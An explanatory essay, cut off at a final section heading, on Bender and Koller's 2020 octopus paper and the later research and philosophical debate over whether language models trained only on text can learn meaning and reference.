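# Bender and Koller's Octopus Paper and the Debate over Whether Language Models Understand

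## What does the octopus paper argue?

The "octopus paper" is a nickname for Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), a position paper that argues that a computer system cannot learn what language means from text alone. NLU stands for natural language understanding. The nickname comes from a story in the paper about an octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable and learns to imitate one of the two people talking over it. Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller is a computational linguist at Saarland University in Germany. They presented the paper that July at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading venue for natural language processing (NLP), the building and study of computer systems that work with human language.

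Bender and Koller had in mind the language models of 2018 and 2019. A language model learns to predict text. Its developers collect a very large body of writing, hide some of the words, have the model predict them, and adjust its internal numbers to make the right prediction more likely next time. BERT, which Google released in 2018, learned mainly by filling gaps in sentences. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, learned to predict the next word, so it could also continue whatever a user typed. Researchers used such models to raise scores on many tests that seem to require a grasp of meaning, such as answering questions about a passage, and some began to write as though the models understood what they read. BERT's developers, for example, described one of its training exercises as a way to get "a model that understands sentence relationships".

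Bender and Koller replied that the sentence is a gross overclaim if "understands" has its ordinary human sense, and that people who use the word as a technical term should define it. They also had evidence that high scores can mislead. In 2019, Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao had found that BERT did surprisingly well on a test of argument comprehension, but that its score fell to chance when they added negated versions of the test items, which balanced out the words that had hinted at the right answers. That finding covered only one model and one test, and Bender and Koller wanted an argument that would hold for any model of the kind.

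The debate was already two years old when the octopus paper appeared in 2020. Ruder (2018), in *Learning Meaning in NLP*, described a Twitter discussion about whether a model can learn the meaning of a sentence from raw text alone. He argued that predicting text gives some signal about meaning, but that a model needs stronger built-in assumptions to get much further. In a podcast interview, Gradient Dissent's *Emily M. Bender — Language Models and Linguistics*, Bender recalled that she kept getting into such arguments and wrote the paper with Koller in the hope of ending them, but they continued. The 2020 conference had a special track for papers that took stock of the field, because the organisers wanted help in judging how much the community had accomplished and where it should head, according to ACL's *2020Q1 Reports* (2020). The octopus paper won the award for best theme paper (ACL 2020,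 2020). The overall best paper award went to a method for finding failures in NLP systems. Carlos Guestrin, one of the method's inventors, shared Bender and Koller's distrust, telling the University of Washington's Allen School (2020) that models with near-human scores still show "a basic lack of understanding of the tasks".

### Form, meaning and intent

By form, Bender and Koller mean anything observable about language: marks on a page, bytes in a file, movements of the mouth or the hands. Meaning connects form to something that isn't language. People talk in order to achieve something, if only to keep each other company, and the paper's term for what a speaker wants to achieve is communicative intent. Let E be the set of expressions and I the set of communicative intents. Meaning is then a relation

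M ⊆ E × I,

a set of pairs (e, i) in which a speaker can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. To understand is to retrieve i given e. A second relation does part of the work. Each expression has a standing meaning, which is what stays constant across all the contexts in which people use it, and with S as the set of standing meanings a language such as English supplies

C ⊆ E × S.

One of the paper's examples is "Open the window!". The expression e is the string of characters, or the sound. Its standing meaning s is roughly a request that the hearer get a window open, with the situation determining which one. Bender and Koller require only that s have an interpretation, some way of checking it against a model of the world, and don't choose among linguists' theories of its form. The intent i changes with the occasion. A cook with a smoking pan wants the nearest guest to let the smoke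 out, but someone who shouts the same words up to a flatmate from the pavement may want the flatmate to throw down the keys. C pairs the sentence with the same s both times, while M pairs it with two different intents. The hearer works out i from s and from what he or she knows about the situation and the speaker. A text-only model gets e and the sentences around it. It may well learn that "It's stuffy in here" often comes just before, but its data include neither the window nor the speaker's intent.

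### The octopus

In the paper's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus on the sea floor, listens in on the cable. O knows no English and cannot see the islands, but he is very good at spotting statistical patterns and can listen for as long as he likes. In time he can predict with great accuracy how B will answer A, and he notices that certain words appear in similar contexts and are roughly interchangeable. One day, out of loneliness, O cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. Bender told Gradient Dissent that the animal was originally a dolphin, but an octopus was funnier and its surroundings are less like a human's.

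A begins with small talk. In the slides of the conference talk, which the University of Washington's *Neural language models* reproduces for a course, A remarks on a pretty sunset and O answers that it reminds him of lava lamps. Bender and Koller think O could keep this up because small talk is mostly social and a reply only has to fit what came before, so skill at prediction is enough.

Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B detailed instructions for building one and asks how it could be better. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refer to, so he cannot build one. He may notice that the message resembles earlier ones about mangos and nails, to which B often answered "Cool idea, great job!", and send that. A may be quite satisfied. Bender and Koller use the example to show what the listener contributes to a conversation. A assumes that whoever wrote the English sentence meant something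 by it, works out its standing meaning, and combines that with her guesses about B's state of mind. She supplies all the sense in the reply. People have long read meaning into the output of machines in the same way, and Bender and Koller cite the users of ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s, who grew attached to it although they knew it was a program.

Finally a bear attacks. A has a couple of sticks and begs for a way to make a weapon of them. Now a vague compliment won't do. A useful answer has to fit the actual sticks and the actual bear, and here, the authors say, O would give himself away if the bear didn't eat A first. (They put the same plea to GPT-2 and got useless advice.)

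Michael (2020), in *To Dissect an Octopus*, the fullest early analysis of the debate, reads Bender and Koller as arguing that O lacks meaning because of what he had to learn from, and that he will therefore fail somewhere, sooner or later. Many at the conference took the inference to run the other way, with the bear as a test that would settle whether O understands. Bender wrote in the conference chat that the point was to show what is missing from O's input, regardless of when he could fool A. This reading answers some obvious objections, such as that B might not know how to fight a bear either. But it also means that the story proves less than it appears to, because it gives no independent reason to think O must fail. The bear scene also mixes knowing what words refer to with being resourceful in an emergency.

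The paper also describes two narrower thought experiments. In the first, a language model of any type trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but gets no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs. The meaning of a Java program is the function it computes from inputs to outputs, so examiners test the model by giving it a program and asking for the program's output. In the second, a model trains on English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing connecting the two. Examiners then show it a picture and ask how many of the dogs in it are jumping. Bender and Koller call both tests ridiculous, and argue that they are unfair because the training data lack the information needed to pass. The first model never gets to see what programs do when they run, and the second never gets a link between words and pictures.

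### What it takes from Searle and Harnad

Readers often take the octopus for a new version of the Chinese Room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. In it, a person who speaks no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following rules in books. From outside, the room seems to understand Chinese, but Searle claims that nothing inside it does. He assumes from the start that the room's answers are perfect, so no machine's performance could count against his claim.

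Bender and Koller don't assume, as Searle does, that the system behaves as if it understands. They ask how it could come to behave that way if the process that built it also had access only to form, and they predict that it would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". Bender told Gradient Dissent that Searle imagines a finished system, as does Alan Turing in his test of whether a judge can tell a machine from a person in written conversation, whereas the octopus has to learn. This makes the octopus argument slightly more open to evidence than Searle's. But they predict only that the system would fail some test, so passing any particular test wouldn't refute the prediction.

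The argument also draws on the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad set out in 1990. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese dictionary with Chinese definitions can look up word after word without ever learning what any of them stands for. At some point the symbols have to be connected to things. Bender and Koller apply this claim to learners with unlimited text and computing power. In the interview, Bender gave her own version, asking whether a visitor could learn Thai in a library that holds every book in Thai and nothing in any other language. She allowed that the visitor might look for an illustrated encyclopedia or recognise a Thai *Curious George* from its cover, but in both cases the visitor would be using something besides form. A human visitor also already has a language and a good idea of what books tend to be about. That is her point,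 but it also makes the comparison imperfect, because readers' intuitions about being lost in the library are a poor guide to what a very different learner could do with the same books.

### Children and television

Bender and Koller argue that research on children contradicts one reason people give for thinking that text might be enough, which is that children seem to pick up language just by hearing it. Their main experimental evidence is the psychologist Patricia Kuhl's work. *The Developing Social Brain* describes the set-up: nine-month-old American babies from English-speaking homes either played and looked at books with a Mandarin speaker, watched films of the same speaker, or heard her through headphones. *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception* reports that after twelve sessions, only the babies who had met the speaker in person could again tell apart Mandarin speech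 sounds that English does not distinguish.

The paper's other evidence comes from research on joint attention, in which a child and an adult attend to the same thing and both know it. Dare Baldwin found that toddlers of 18 to 20 months learned a label from someone who shared their attention, but not from someone who spoke it from behind a screen. Michael Tomasello and Michael Farrar found that toddlers had larger vocabularies if their caregivers tended to name what the child was already looking at.

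Kuhl's result is hard to apply to machines because it concerns learning to tell sounds apart, which is a matter of form. If it carried over, machines couldn't learn form from passive exposure, yet everyone agrees that language models do, in great detail. Television also provides more than form, since it shows a speaker and often the things she is talking about. *Social Interaction Affects Neural Outcomes of Sign Language Learning* mentions hearing children whose deaf parents tried and failed to teach them spoken English with it. So the television cases, if they show anything general, suggest that words with pictures aren't enough either, which Bender and Koller don't want to say about machines. Even in babies, the limit on passive learning isn't general, since *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing* also cites infants who regained a sensitivity to foreign faces from videos and to foreign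 musical rhythms from a CD.

Baldwin's finding is more relevant because it concerns words and what they name. It supports the claim that toddlers rely on shared attention, but it does not show that every possible learner must. Bender and Koller cautiously infer that because children don't learn meaning from form alone, "we should not expect machines to do so either". This rebuts the argument from children, but it is weak support for the claim that learning meaning from form alone is impossible, which needs a separate argument.

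### The argument step by step

It comes from something like the following, which the paper doesn't set out as a list.

1. Meaning is the relation M between expressions and communicative intents, and intents concern things outside language.
2. Standing meaning also connects expressions to things outside language, since it must have an interpretation.
3. The training data of a text-only model consist of expressions.
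4. A learner cannot acquire a relation between expressions and something else from data that contain only the expressions.
5. So a text-only model can learn neither M nor C.
6. To understand is to retrieve i given e, which requires M. So a text-only model does not understand.

The first two premises are definitions, and the third follows from Bender and Koller's definition of a language model as any system trained only on string prediction. Together they imply that the training data contains no pairs (e, i) or (e, s). This already establishes much of the conclusion, which may be why Bender has called it a category error to credit such a system with a grasp of meaning. Someone who thinks that part of a word's meaning lies in its links to other words can reject premise 1. Bender and Koller anticipate this objection and reply that they made their definition as general as they could, and that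 a definition without the link to the world would leave out what language is for. They reject the suggestion that a network's internal representations are themselves meanings for the same reason. They argue that the representations lack interpretations, so they aren't standing meanings, and that they won't get a coconut catapult built, so they aren't intents.

Premise 4 doesn't follow from the definitions, because data that contain no pairs can still contain information about them. As Michael points out, statisticians routinely estimate quantities they never observe from the effects of those quantities, provided they can assume enough about the process that produced the effects. Bender and Koller describe the messages as a projection of A and B's intents into linguistic form, and they accept that what O learns is a reflection of those intents. They call reconstructing the intents from the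 forms alone "hopeless". They may be right, but that depends on how much the projection preserves, and the thought experiments illustrate the claim but don't prove it. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, has students consider an octopus that runs through possible theories of the world above the sea and settles on the simplest one that explains the messages. He sees no clear reason why that should be impossible in principle.

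Bender and Koller answer the objection that there is an enormous amount of text by arguing that the quantity doesn't matter. People keep having new things to say about a changing world, so an O that hasn't grasped M would have to memorise infinitely many exchanges. This argument would be decisive if memorising were the only alternative to grasping M, but that isn't obvious even for their octopus, which generalises from mangos to coconuts.

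### What the argument leaves out

The paper's conclusion is narrower than its most often quoted claim, that meaning cannot be learned from form alone. Reading comprehension datasets contain information about how pieces of text relate in meaning, so a model trained on them might learn some aspects of meaning, and Bender and Koller write that their arguments "do not apply" there. They say much the same about text paired with photographs or sounds, and about records of interaction, such as dialogues with notes on whether the listener understood. They also say that what a text-only model has learned may help another system learn meaning later. They call it a useful but incomplete reflection of meaning, and they give the same answer to people who say that BERT must have learned something. Bender told Gradient Dissent that a voice assistant that sets a timer on request has understood to a certain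 extent, because its training tied words to something outside language. By the same reasoning, the argument does not strictly apply to a chatbot that is trained further on people's ratings of its answers.

Bender and Koller leave some cases unsettled. Users could get GPT-2 to summarise a passage by typing "tl;dr" after it, which can be seen as either a trick without understanding or the result of a training signal that goes beyond pure form. The Java code on GitHub includes unit tests, which are short checks that specify what code should return, and Bender and Koller concede that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from them. They add that the learner's developer would first have to equip it to recognise and interpret the tests, but critics dispute this.

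In 2018 Guillaume Lample and colleagues built systems that learned to translate from separate bodies of text in two languages, without any human translations. Bender and Koller concede that if such systems became as accurate as those that learn from human translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They suggest, however, that accurate translation might not require a system to understand either language. That would preserve their thesis, but if a system can translate as well as the best systems without M, it becomes harder to explain why advice about a bear should need M, and the prediction that a sensitive enough test will expose the octopus loses much of its support.

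## Can a system recover meaning from text alone?

Bender and Koller predicted that a text-only system would fail some test, and in an appendix they tried two tests on GPT-2. In December 2019 they gave it a short scene in which a man called Robinson, chased by a bear and holding some sticks, asks a survivalist what to do, and had it write the survivalist's reply. None of the five replies would have helped. One told Robinson to punch the bear and run to the store, and another told him to put the sticks over his head, after which his heart would stop and he would feel no fear. They also had the model complete "Three plus five equals" five times. It answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. Bender and Koller attributed the bear advice to GPT-2 not knowing what the words meant, and they wrote that the sum was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model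 that learns only by predicting text.

Results from GPT-3 contradicted the claim about the sum within a few months. GPT-3, OpenAI's next model, was still a pure language model, and it got the arithmetic right when the blogger Gwern Branwen tried the same kinds of prompt on it in 2020. It also produced reasonable-sounding advice about the bear. Julian Michael, who reports these trials in *To Dissect an Octopus*, was not much impressed by the advice, because Branwen had to engineer the prompt with care and GPT-3's training data almost certainly included official guidance on bears. That objection seems fair for the bear. A model can also memorise that three plus five is eight, but that makes the sum a bad example of something no pure language model could do.

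Models have since become much more capable. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, observe that people can now have long, coherent conversations with the leading models, and find it hard to maintain that these models "do not understand language at all". Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, cites an experiment in which models passed the Turing test. Bender and Koller had called the octopus's task a weak form of that test, because A has no reason to suspect that she is talking to anyone but B.

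### Was the test meant to be taken?

On Michael's reading, the bear and catapult examples are "illustrative, not diagnostic", so a good answer about bears does not affect Bender and Koller's argument.

This account of the logic is right, but it doesn't fit everything in the paper. Bender and Koller write that O's use of language "will eventually diverge" from that of someone with real intents to communicate, and they offer GPT-2's failures as support. At the conference, a participant took the thesis to be that some test will always tell the two kinds of system apart. Koller agreed, and added that unrestricted communication would eventually expose the one that had learned only form. This is a prediction about behaviour. If the thesis implies that a text-only system will eventually fail, then a long run of passes has to count against the thesis, even though Bender and Koller don't say when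 the failure will come.

Michael explains well why the GPT-2 trials were weak evidence. The octopus practises the task he will later face, answering as B would. GPT-2 was trained to continue web pages, but Bender and Koller judged its continuations by whether they were true or useful. One of its wrong sums appeared in what looks like fan fiction about the film *Frozen*, where a character may well get a sum wrong. People also tend to write down what is unusual, so "pigs fly" may be more common in text than "pigs walk". A model that had learned a great deal about pigs could still follow "pigs" with "fly".

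### What the leading models can't tell us

The conversations that impress Futrell and Mahowald would be strong evidence against Bender and Koller's thesis if models trained only on text had produced them. But developers also train the leading systems on images, people's judgements of their answers and the results of running code, so the argument doesn't cover these systems.

Lupyan notes that base models, which have learned only from predicting text, make "lousy conversationalists", and that the public ignored GPT-3 until OpenAI trained it further and released the result as ChatGPT. A defender of the octopus paper could take this as confirmation that text alone isn't enough, but the further training can be slight. In Lupyan's preliminary tests, base models struggled to write sentences that were grammatical but meaningless. The ability seems to appear after training on a small set of example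 instructions and answers, none of which involved judging grammar. It's hard to see how those examples could have taught the distinction, so they probably let the model use something it had already learned from text, although this finding is as much about grammar as about meaning.

Futrell and Mahowald also object to the inference that a model trained on strings can represent only strings. By the same reasoning, they say, people who learn a language from sound could represent only sounds. The comparison isn't quite fair to Bender and Koller, since children hear the sounds while looking at the things adults are talking about. The research Futrell and Mahowald cite on grammar supports their objection better. It shows that models trained on flat strings of words represent the nested structure of sentences, which the strings don't display. Models trained only on text are the best ones for studying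 whether something similar happens with meaning.

### How text could carry meaning indirectly

Unit tests in published code are one example. A line such as assertEquals(f(3), 9) means that the function f, given 3, should return 9, and since most published code works, most such lines are true. Michael replies to Bender and Koller that no developer has to equip the learner to interpret these lines. Predicting what comes after "assertEquals(f(3)," in effect means working out f(3), and the best way to predict well over millions of such lines is to learn how the code runs. Other regularities also help. For example, the numbers programmers use to pick items from a list nearly always fall within the list's length. Michael admits that programmers choose what to test, and that a learner might be unable to separate their habits from the rules of the language.

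Michael has a parallel example for English. Suppose O has worked out from the messages where every colour word lies on three scales, from light to dark, warm to cool, and saturated to washed out, without knowing what any of the scales measure. O then swims up to the island and has A show him something light, something dark, something warm, and so on. He can now pick out lavender right away, although nobody has ever shown it to him. Michael asks where O learned the word, and the only answer he can accept is "partly underwater, and partly on land". If O is as clever as the story makes him, the order can't matter either, because hearing "lavender" after the visit would teach him nothing that he couldn't have stored up from hearing it before.

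Bender accepted something like this in the conference chat. She wrote that language is full of structure, so a learner who gets a "toe hold" somewhere can in principle learn a lot from there. The question then becomes how big the toehold has to be, rather than whether text contains meaning. If a handful of demonstrations is enough, the thesis survives in its strict form, but a system could do most of its learning about what words mean from text.

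### What the theorems prove

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, turned the dispute about tests in code into mathematics. They idealise in the learner's favour. Instead of hunting through a corpus for assertions, the learner may put questions to an assertion oracle, which always answers correctly. Write κ for a context, that is, the text to the left and right of an expression. For any two expressions e and e′, the oracle returns

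ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if e and e′ have the same value in κ, and 0 otherwise.

The learner can ask an oracle whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, but it never sees the values. It must turn each expression into a representation after finitely many questions. A second procedure, with no access to the oracle, must then use two representations and a context to determine whether the expressions have the same value in that context. Its answer must always be correct, for every language in the class under study. Merrill and colleagues call this emulation. It captures only whether expressions have the same meaning, which is less than Bender and Koller ask for.

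Their first theorem covers languages that are strongly transparent, meaning that an expression has the same value wherever it can occur. Arithmetic qualifies because 2+6 is 8 in any sum, but Python doesn't, because x can be 2 in one program and 5 in another. Emulation is always possible for strongly transparent languages. Given 2+2, the learner goes through all possible strings, shortest first, and asks the oracle whether each one equals 2+2. The first match is "4", and the learner stores that string's position in the list. It would store the same position for 3+1, so it can check whether two expressions are equal by comparing their stored positions. The search always ends because, if nothing earlier matches, it reaches the original expression.

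For the second theorem, the negative one, Merrill and colleagues construct a family of small Python-like languages that differ only in the value of a name, M. In each language, M stands for some whole number or for infinity. Every program defines a function leq() that checks whether a given number n is less than M. The program then prints either leq() or True. The learner has to determine whether leq() and True have the same value for a given n, which they do exactly when n is less than M.

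Suppose that the bound M is infinite and that the learner stops asking questions after trying values of n up to 100. The oracle has answered "same" every time. It would have given the same answers if M were 101, because every n up to 100 is also less than 101. The learner therefore ends up with identical representations in the two languages and must give identical verdicts. But at n = 150 the right verdicts differ, because 150 is less than infinity but not less than 101, so the learner must be wrong about one of the languages. Asking more questions doesn't help, since there is always a possible bound just above the largest n it has tried.

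The proof is correct, and Merrill and colleagues take it to strengthen Bender and Koller's case. It's much less clear that it reveals a limit of *text*. If the learner could run the programs for every n up to 100, it would see "True" printed 101 times and still have no idea whether there is a bound. An experienced Python programmer who hadn't been told m would be stuck too, and nobody would conclude that she didn't understand Python. Merrill and colleagues compare m to a cryptographic key. A written line that reads M = 101 would reveal the key, but the languages contain no such line. So the theorem seems to concern what anyone can infer from a finite number of yes-or-no comparisons, whether or not they come from text.

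In a footnote, Merrill and colleagues show that the difficulty disappears once n has a ceiling. The learner can then find m, as far as it matters, by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about ten questions for n up to 1,000. The standard of success also permits no errors. A learner that was right about every program anyone will ever write, but wrong about one with an astronomically large n, would fail. The researchers say that they "do not prove anything about natural languages", though they expect English to be harder than code. Their positive theorem needs the same caution, because no real corpus contains the answer to every question a reader might ask.

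### Experiments on models that had only text

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, tested the unit-test dispute directly. They generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten instructions in Karel, a teaching language for steering a robot around a grid. Before each program they put five examples of what it does, each showing the grid before and after the program runs, written as text. They trained a fairly small language model from scratch on this data to predict the next symbol. Given five before-and-after pairs it hadn't seen, the trained model wrote a correct program 92.4 per cent of the time.

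Jin and Rinard tested whether the model kept track of the robot as it wrote, even though the training text never showed the grid halfway through a program. They trained a probe, a small separate network, to read the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle from the model's internal activity after each instruction. One version of the probe scored 79.1 per cent. But the activity might have contained only a list of the instructions so far, from which the probe had learned to work out the robot's movements. To check, they changed what the instructions mean, so that "turn right" moved the robot forward, for example, and trained a new probe to recover the resulting movements from the same activity. If the model had stored only a list, the new rules should have been as easy to apply as the old ones. The score fell to 66.7 per cent, but only to 76.7 per cent under a milder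 change that swapped left and right. Some of the original score therefore probably came from the probe's own learning, but the drop is difficult to explain unless the model represents something about what the instructions do.

Jin and Rinard's result refutes the claim that a developer must equip the learner to interpret tests, since they built in nothing of the kind. It doesn't refute the main thesis, because Bender and Koller already count input-output examples as partial grounding, and every program here came with five correct ones. Karel is also tiny, and the programs had no loops or variables. A more general worry is that probes can find information a model doesn't use. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) cites work in which language models encoded the layout of a simple space and then largely failed to use it. In the Karel model, at least, the probe's score and the share of correct programs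 rose together over the second half of training.

Ordinary English has no assertEquals, but it may have something that does a similar job. After "I have two cats", nobody is likely to write "I don't have a cat", which contradicts it, or "I have a cat", which adds nothing. "One is orange" is fine. In 2022 William Merrill and others had shown that if writers always avoided such redundancy, one could work out from the probabilities of sentence pairs alone whether one sentence entails another, that is, whether the second must be true if the first is. Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried this on real models. For sentences x and y they computed

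log p(xy) − log p(x$) − log p(yy) + log p(y$),

where $ marks the end of a text. Roughly, this compares how surprising y is after x with how surprising y is after itself. A score near zero should mean that x makes y redundant, and hence entails it.

The score separated entailed from non-entailed sentences well above chance on four large collections of examples, and it worked better with models that were better at predicting text. But entailed sentences were more likely to follow, the opposite of what the theory predicted, possibly because people repeat themselves. In samples of books, news, reviews and other writing, Merrill and colleagues found that between 0.24 and 1.88 per cent of sentences were already entailed by the five before them. They roughly estimated that writers who avoided redundancy would produce fewer than one such sentence in 20,000.

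So next-word probabilities carry information about entailment, though not for the reason given in the theory. It is harder to say how much of that information is about meaning. An entailed sentence tends to share words with the sentence that entails it, and language models tend to repeat words. Merrill and colleagues compared their test with one based on sentence length, which wouldn't detect this effect. Bender and Koller had cited a study showing that BERT did well on one of the same four collections by relying on overlapping words, and scored well below chance on examples designed to make that strategy fail. The result for "and" and "or" is somewhat reassuring, because the original, unreversed test worked better there, which a simple preference for repetition wouldn't predict.

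### Matching words to pictures without captions

The most direct challenge comes from work on vision. In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) more or less ran Bender and Koller's thought experiment with English text and unconnected photographs.

They started from language models and vision models that other people had trained separately. Each model turns its input, a caption or a photograph, into a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where similar inputs lie close together. The method, which is never given a photograph paired with its caption, sorts each set of points into 30 clusters and looks for the pairing of text clusters with image clusters that best preserves the pattern of distances. For example, if dogs are near cats and far from aeroplanes in one space, the matching clusters should be similarly placed in the other. The method then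 rotates one set of points onto the other, re-matches individual points and repeats.

Averaged over 21 combinations of models, about 15 per cent of the candidates ended up closer than the true match. Chance would give 50 per cent. CLIP, a system that learned from 400 million captioned images, gets 0.06 per cent. Asked to sort small photographs into ten named categories, the unpaired systems chose correctly 47.4 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for guessing. This is coarse, as Schnaus and colleagues say, and nowhere near counting how many dogs are jumping. It is also far too good for data that contain no information about which words go with which pictures. (Whether a match of this kind makes the words *refer* to anything is a further question.)

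The method can be unreliable. In *From Pairwise to Collective*, Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard, under which no more than 5 per cent of candidates may rank above the true match. Fitting one text model to one vision model failed in 68 of 105 attempts, but fitting several models of each kind together succeeded in all 21 combinations. In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) think that such findings undermine the octopus argument, but they allow that the shared structure might partly come from the algorithms that build the spaces, or from the fact that people on Earth produced all the data.

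Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, come close to quantifying Bender's toehold. They prove that, in an idealised setting, two systems can learn the same representation of the world up to a rotation, and that if the representation has k dimensions, k matched examples are enough to determine the rotation. For their text model, whose representation has 384 dimensions, that would be a few hundred captioned pictures.

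Balestriero and LeCun are less encouraging about next-word prediction. The theorem applies to systems that learn from two independent descriptions of the same scene. A language model learns from the beginning and continuation of one document, which share a style and choice of words as well as a subject, and they argue that it uses part of its capacity on the style and wording. On the same collection of texts, their method needed 21.6 million samples to reach the level of agreement with a vision model that next-word prediction reached after 900 million. Their text model, with 109 million adjustable numbers, also agreed with the vision model better than a language model with 72 billion. But it had the advantage of training data in which someone had already identified which descriptions were of the same scene, as Bender and Koller would be quick to point out.

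## Do a text-trained model's words refer to anything?

Suppose the octopus has learned everything he can from the islanders' messages, and he telegraphs to A that a ripe coconut makes good ammunition. Does his word "coconut" refer to coconuts, so that his message is true or false of them? The experiments that match words to pictures don't settle this, because philosophers disagree about what makes anyone's words refer to things. Reference may require the kind of involvement with the world that people have, or, as *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) suggests, the human way of referring may be only one of several.

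Bender and Koller's argument depends on three claims: that meaning connects words to the world, that the octopus has to find this connection for himself, and that he can't find it in the messages. The main replies reject different parts of this argument.

### Does the word need an intention behind it?

For Bender and Koller, a word means what people can use it to communicate. When A describes her catapult, she has coconuts in mind and wants B to think of them too. The octopus doesn't know that the signal stands for a fruit, so he can't want B to think of one. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue that the octopus's isolation doesn't matter, but they first borrow an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam that makes Bender and Koller's view attractive. Suppose ants crawling over the sand accidentally trace the letters of "coconut". The trail isn't about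 coconuts, even if a passer-by reads it that way, and the obvious explanation is that the ants didn't mean anything by it.

But what a speaker has in mind doesn't determine what her word means. Another of Putnam's examples is that many English speakers can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and calls it a beech, she has said something false, even though she was trying to say something true about that tree. Bender and Koller can answer that standing meaning accounts for this. It comes from convention, and the convention exists only because many people have used the word with intentions of their own. That seems right, but if other people's intentions fix what "coconut" means, it is no longer obvious that the octopus needs an intention too.

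### What the messages teach about coconuts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, question whether meaning depends on reference. They think it comes mainly from conceptual role, which is how a concept relates to other concepts. A postage stamp could be made of glass or be larger than a house, and intelligent ants might use a scent as one. Anyone who knows that you pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered can recognise these as stamps without having considered them in advance. People can also think about an aphid-sized accordion, although there isn't one to refer to.

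On this view the octopus knows a good deal about coconuts. He can gather from the messages that they grow on palms, have hard shells and hurt when they land on someone. Like Michael, Piantadosi and Hill think one can infer hidden causes from their effects, in this case people's concepts from the text they produced. They also cite a mathematical result that one can sometimes reconstruct the shape of a changing system with many dimensions from a record of only one dimension. They admit that the octopus doesn't know what a coconut looks like, but they think he still has an incomplete concept of one, just as someone can have a concept of water without knowing that it is H₂O.

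A version of Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment shows that conceptual role can't be all there is to reference. Suppose there is a second pair of islands where the palms bear a fruit that looks, tastes and flies exactly like a coconut but belongs to an unrelated species. The people there call it "coconut". Their messages could match A and B's word for word, so an octopus listening to either cable would learn the same conceptual role, even though the two words stand for different fruits. Piantadosi and Hill can reply that conceptual role doesn't have to fully account for reference, because they treat reference as one optional part of a word's role. This reply is more convincing for "justice" than for "coconut". Their accordion example is also less of a problem for Bender and Koller than it looks, since a speaker can have an intent that concerns something imaginary.

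Part of this disagreement is over terminology. Magnus Sahlgren and Fredrik Carlsson complained in 2021 that critics of language models treat understanding as a single thing that a system either has or lacks. They agreed with Bender and Koller that a language model by itself can't carry out an instruction in the world, but they thought it could in principle master language about as well as a person. On this view, the octopus could discuss coconuts but be unable to fetch one. Bender and Koller say the octopus has a reflection of meaning, and Piantadosi and Hill say it has part of the meaning, but both pairs could agree on what it can and can't do.

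### A map that fits the island

The systems that matched captions to photographs relied on a similarity between two patterns of distances. Perhaps a similar match connects the octopus's words to the things on the island. Anders Søgaard, a researcher at the University of Copenhagen, uses this idea to answer the octopus argument in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (2025). He argues that the octopus's representation of a coconut needn't resemble a coconut, but must relate to the octopus's other representations roughly as coconuts relate to other things.

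One of Søgaard's arguments is that if models learned only how words relate to each other, nobody could extract a bilingual dictionary from models trained on separate texts in two languages. Researchers have done this, so he concludes that models must learn more. The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a dictionary only links words to other words. An octopus could discover that "coconut" matches "noix de coco" without connecting either to actual coconuts. The matches between text and photographs are better evidence. Even there, Søgaard claims only what he calls weak referential semantics, a link from words to some representation of the world, such as a vision model's. He leaves open whether the link extends to the world itself.

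An older objection is that matching patterns are easy to find. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, gives the example of a frog whose brain activity happens to match the pattern of distances between some asteroids. Nobody would conclude that the frog is thinking about asteroids. Williams argues that a match gives a representation its content only if the system exploits it, meaning that the system's processing responds to the relations that make up the pattern and its success depends on how well the pattern fits the thing represented.

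There is some evidence that language models meet the first condition. Jack Merullo and colleagues found that adding the same set of numbers to a model's internal activity moved its answer from "Poland" towards "Warsaw" and from "China" towards "Beijing", although it had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. The second condition is harder to establish for a system that deals only with text. The octopus's map may fit coconuts just because it fits the way people write about them, and that writing fits coconuts. He would then predict well because his map fits the writing, and its fit with coconuts would be a side effect.

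Williams proposes an experiment to separate the two explanations. Writers probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, so the pattern of words differs from the pattern of capitals. Researchers could push a model's internal map towards one pattern or the other and see which change improves its performance more. Yida Chen and colleagues did something similar when they moved a model's representations of cities away from the true coordinates, which made it worse at naming the cities' countries. But they didn't test the rival explanation, and they scored the answers for truth. Williams thinks that is the wrong measure for a model trained only to predict text, because its task is to produce the likely word even when that word is false. So a text-only model could represent coconuts in this way, but experiments would have to show whether any does.

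### Inheriting the word

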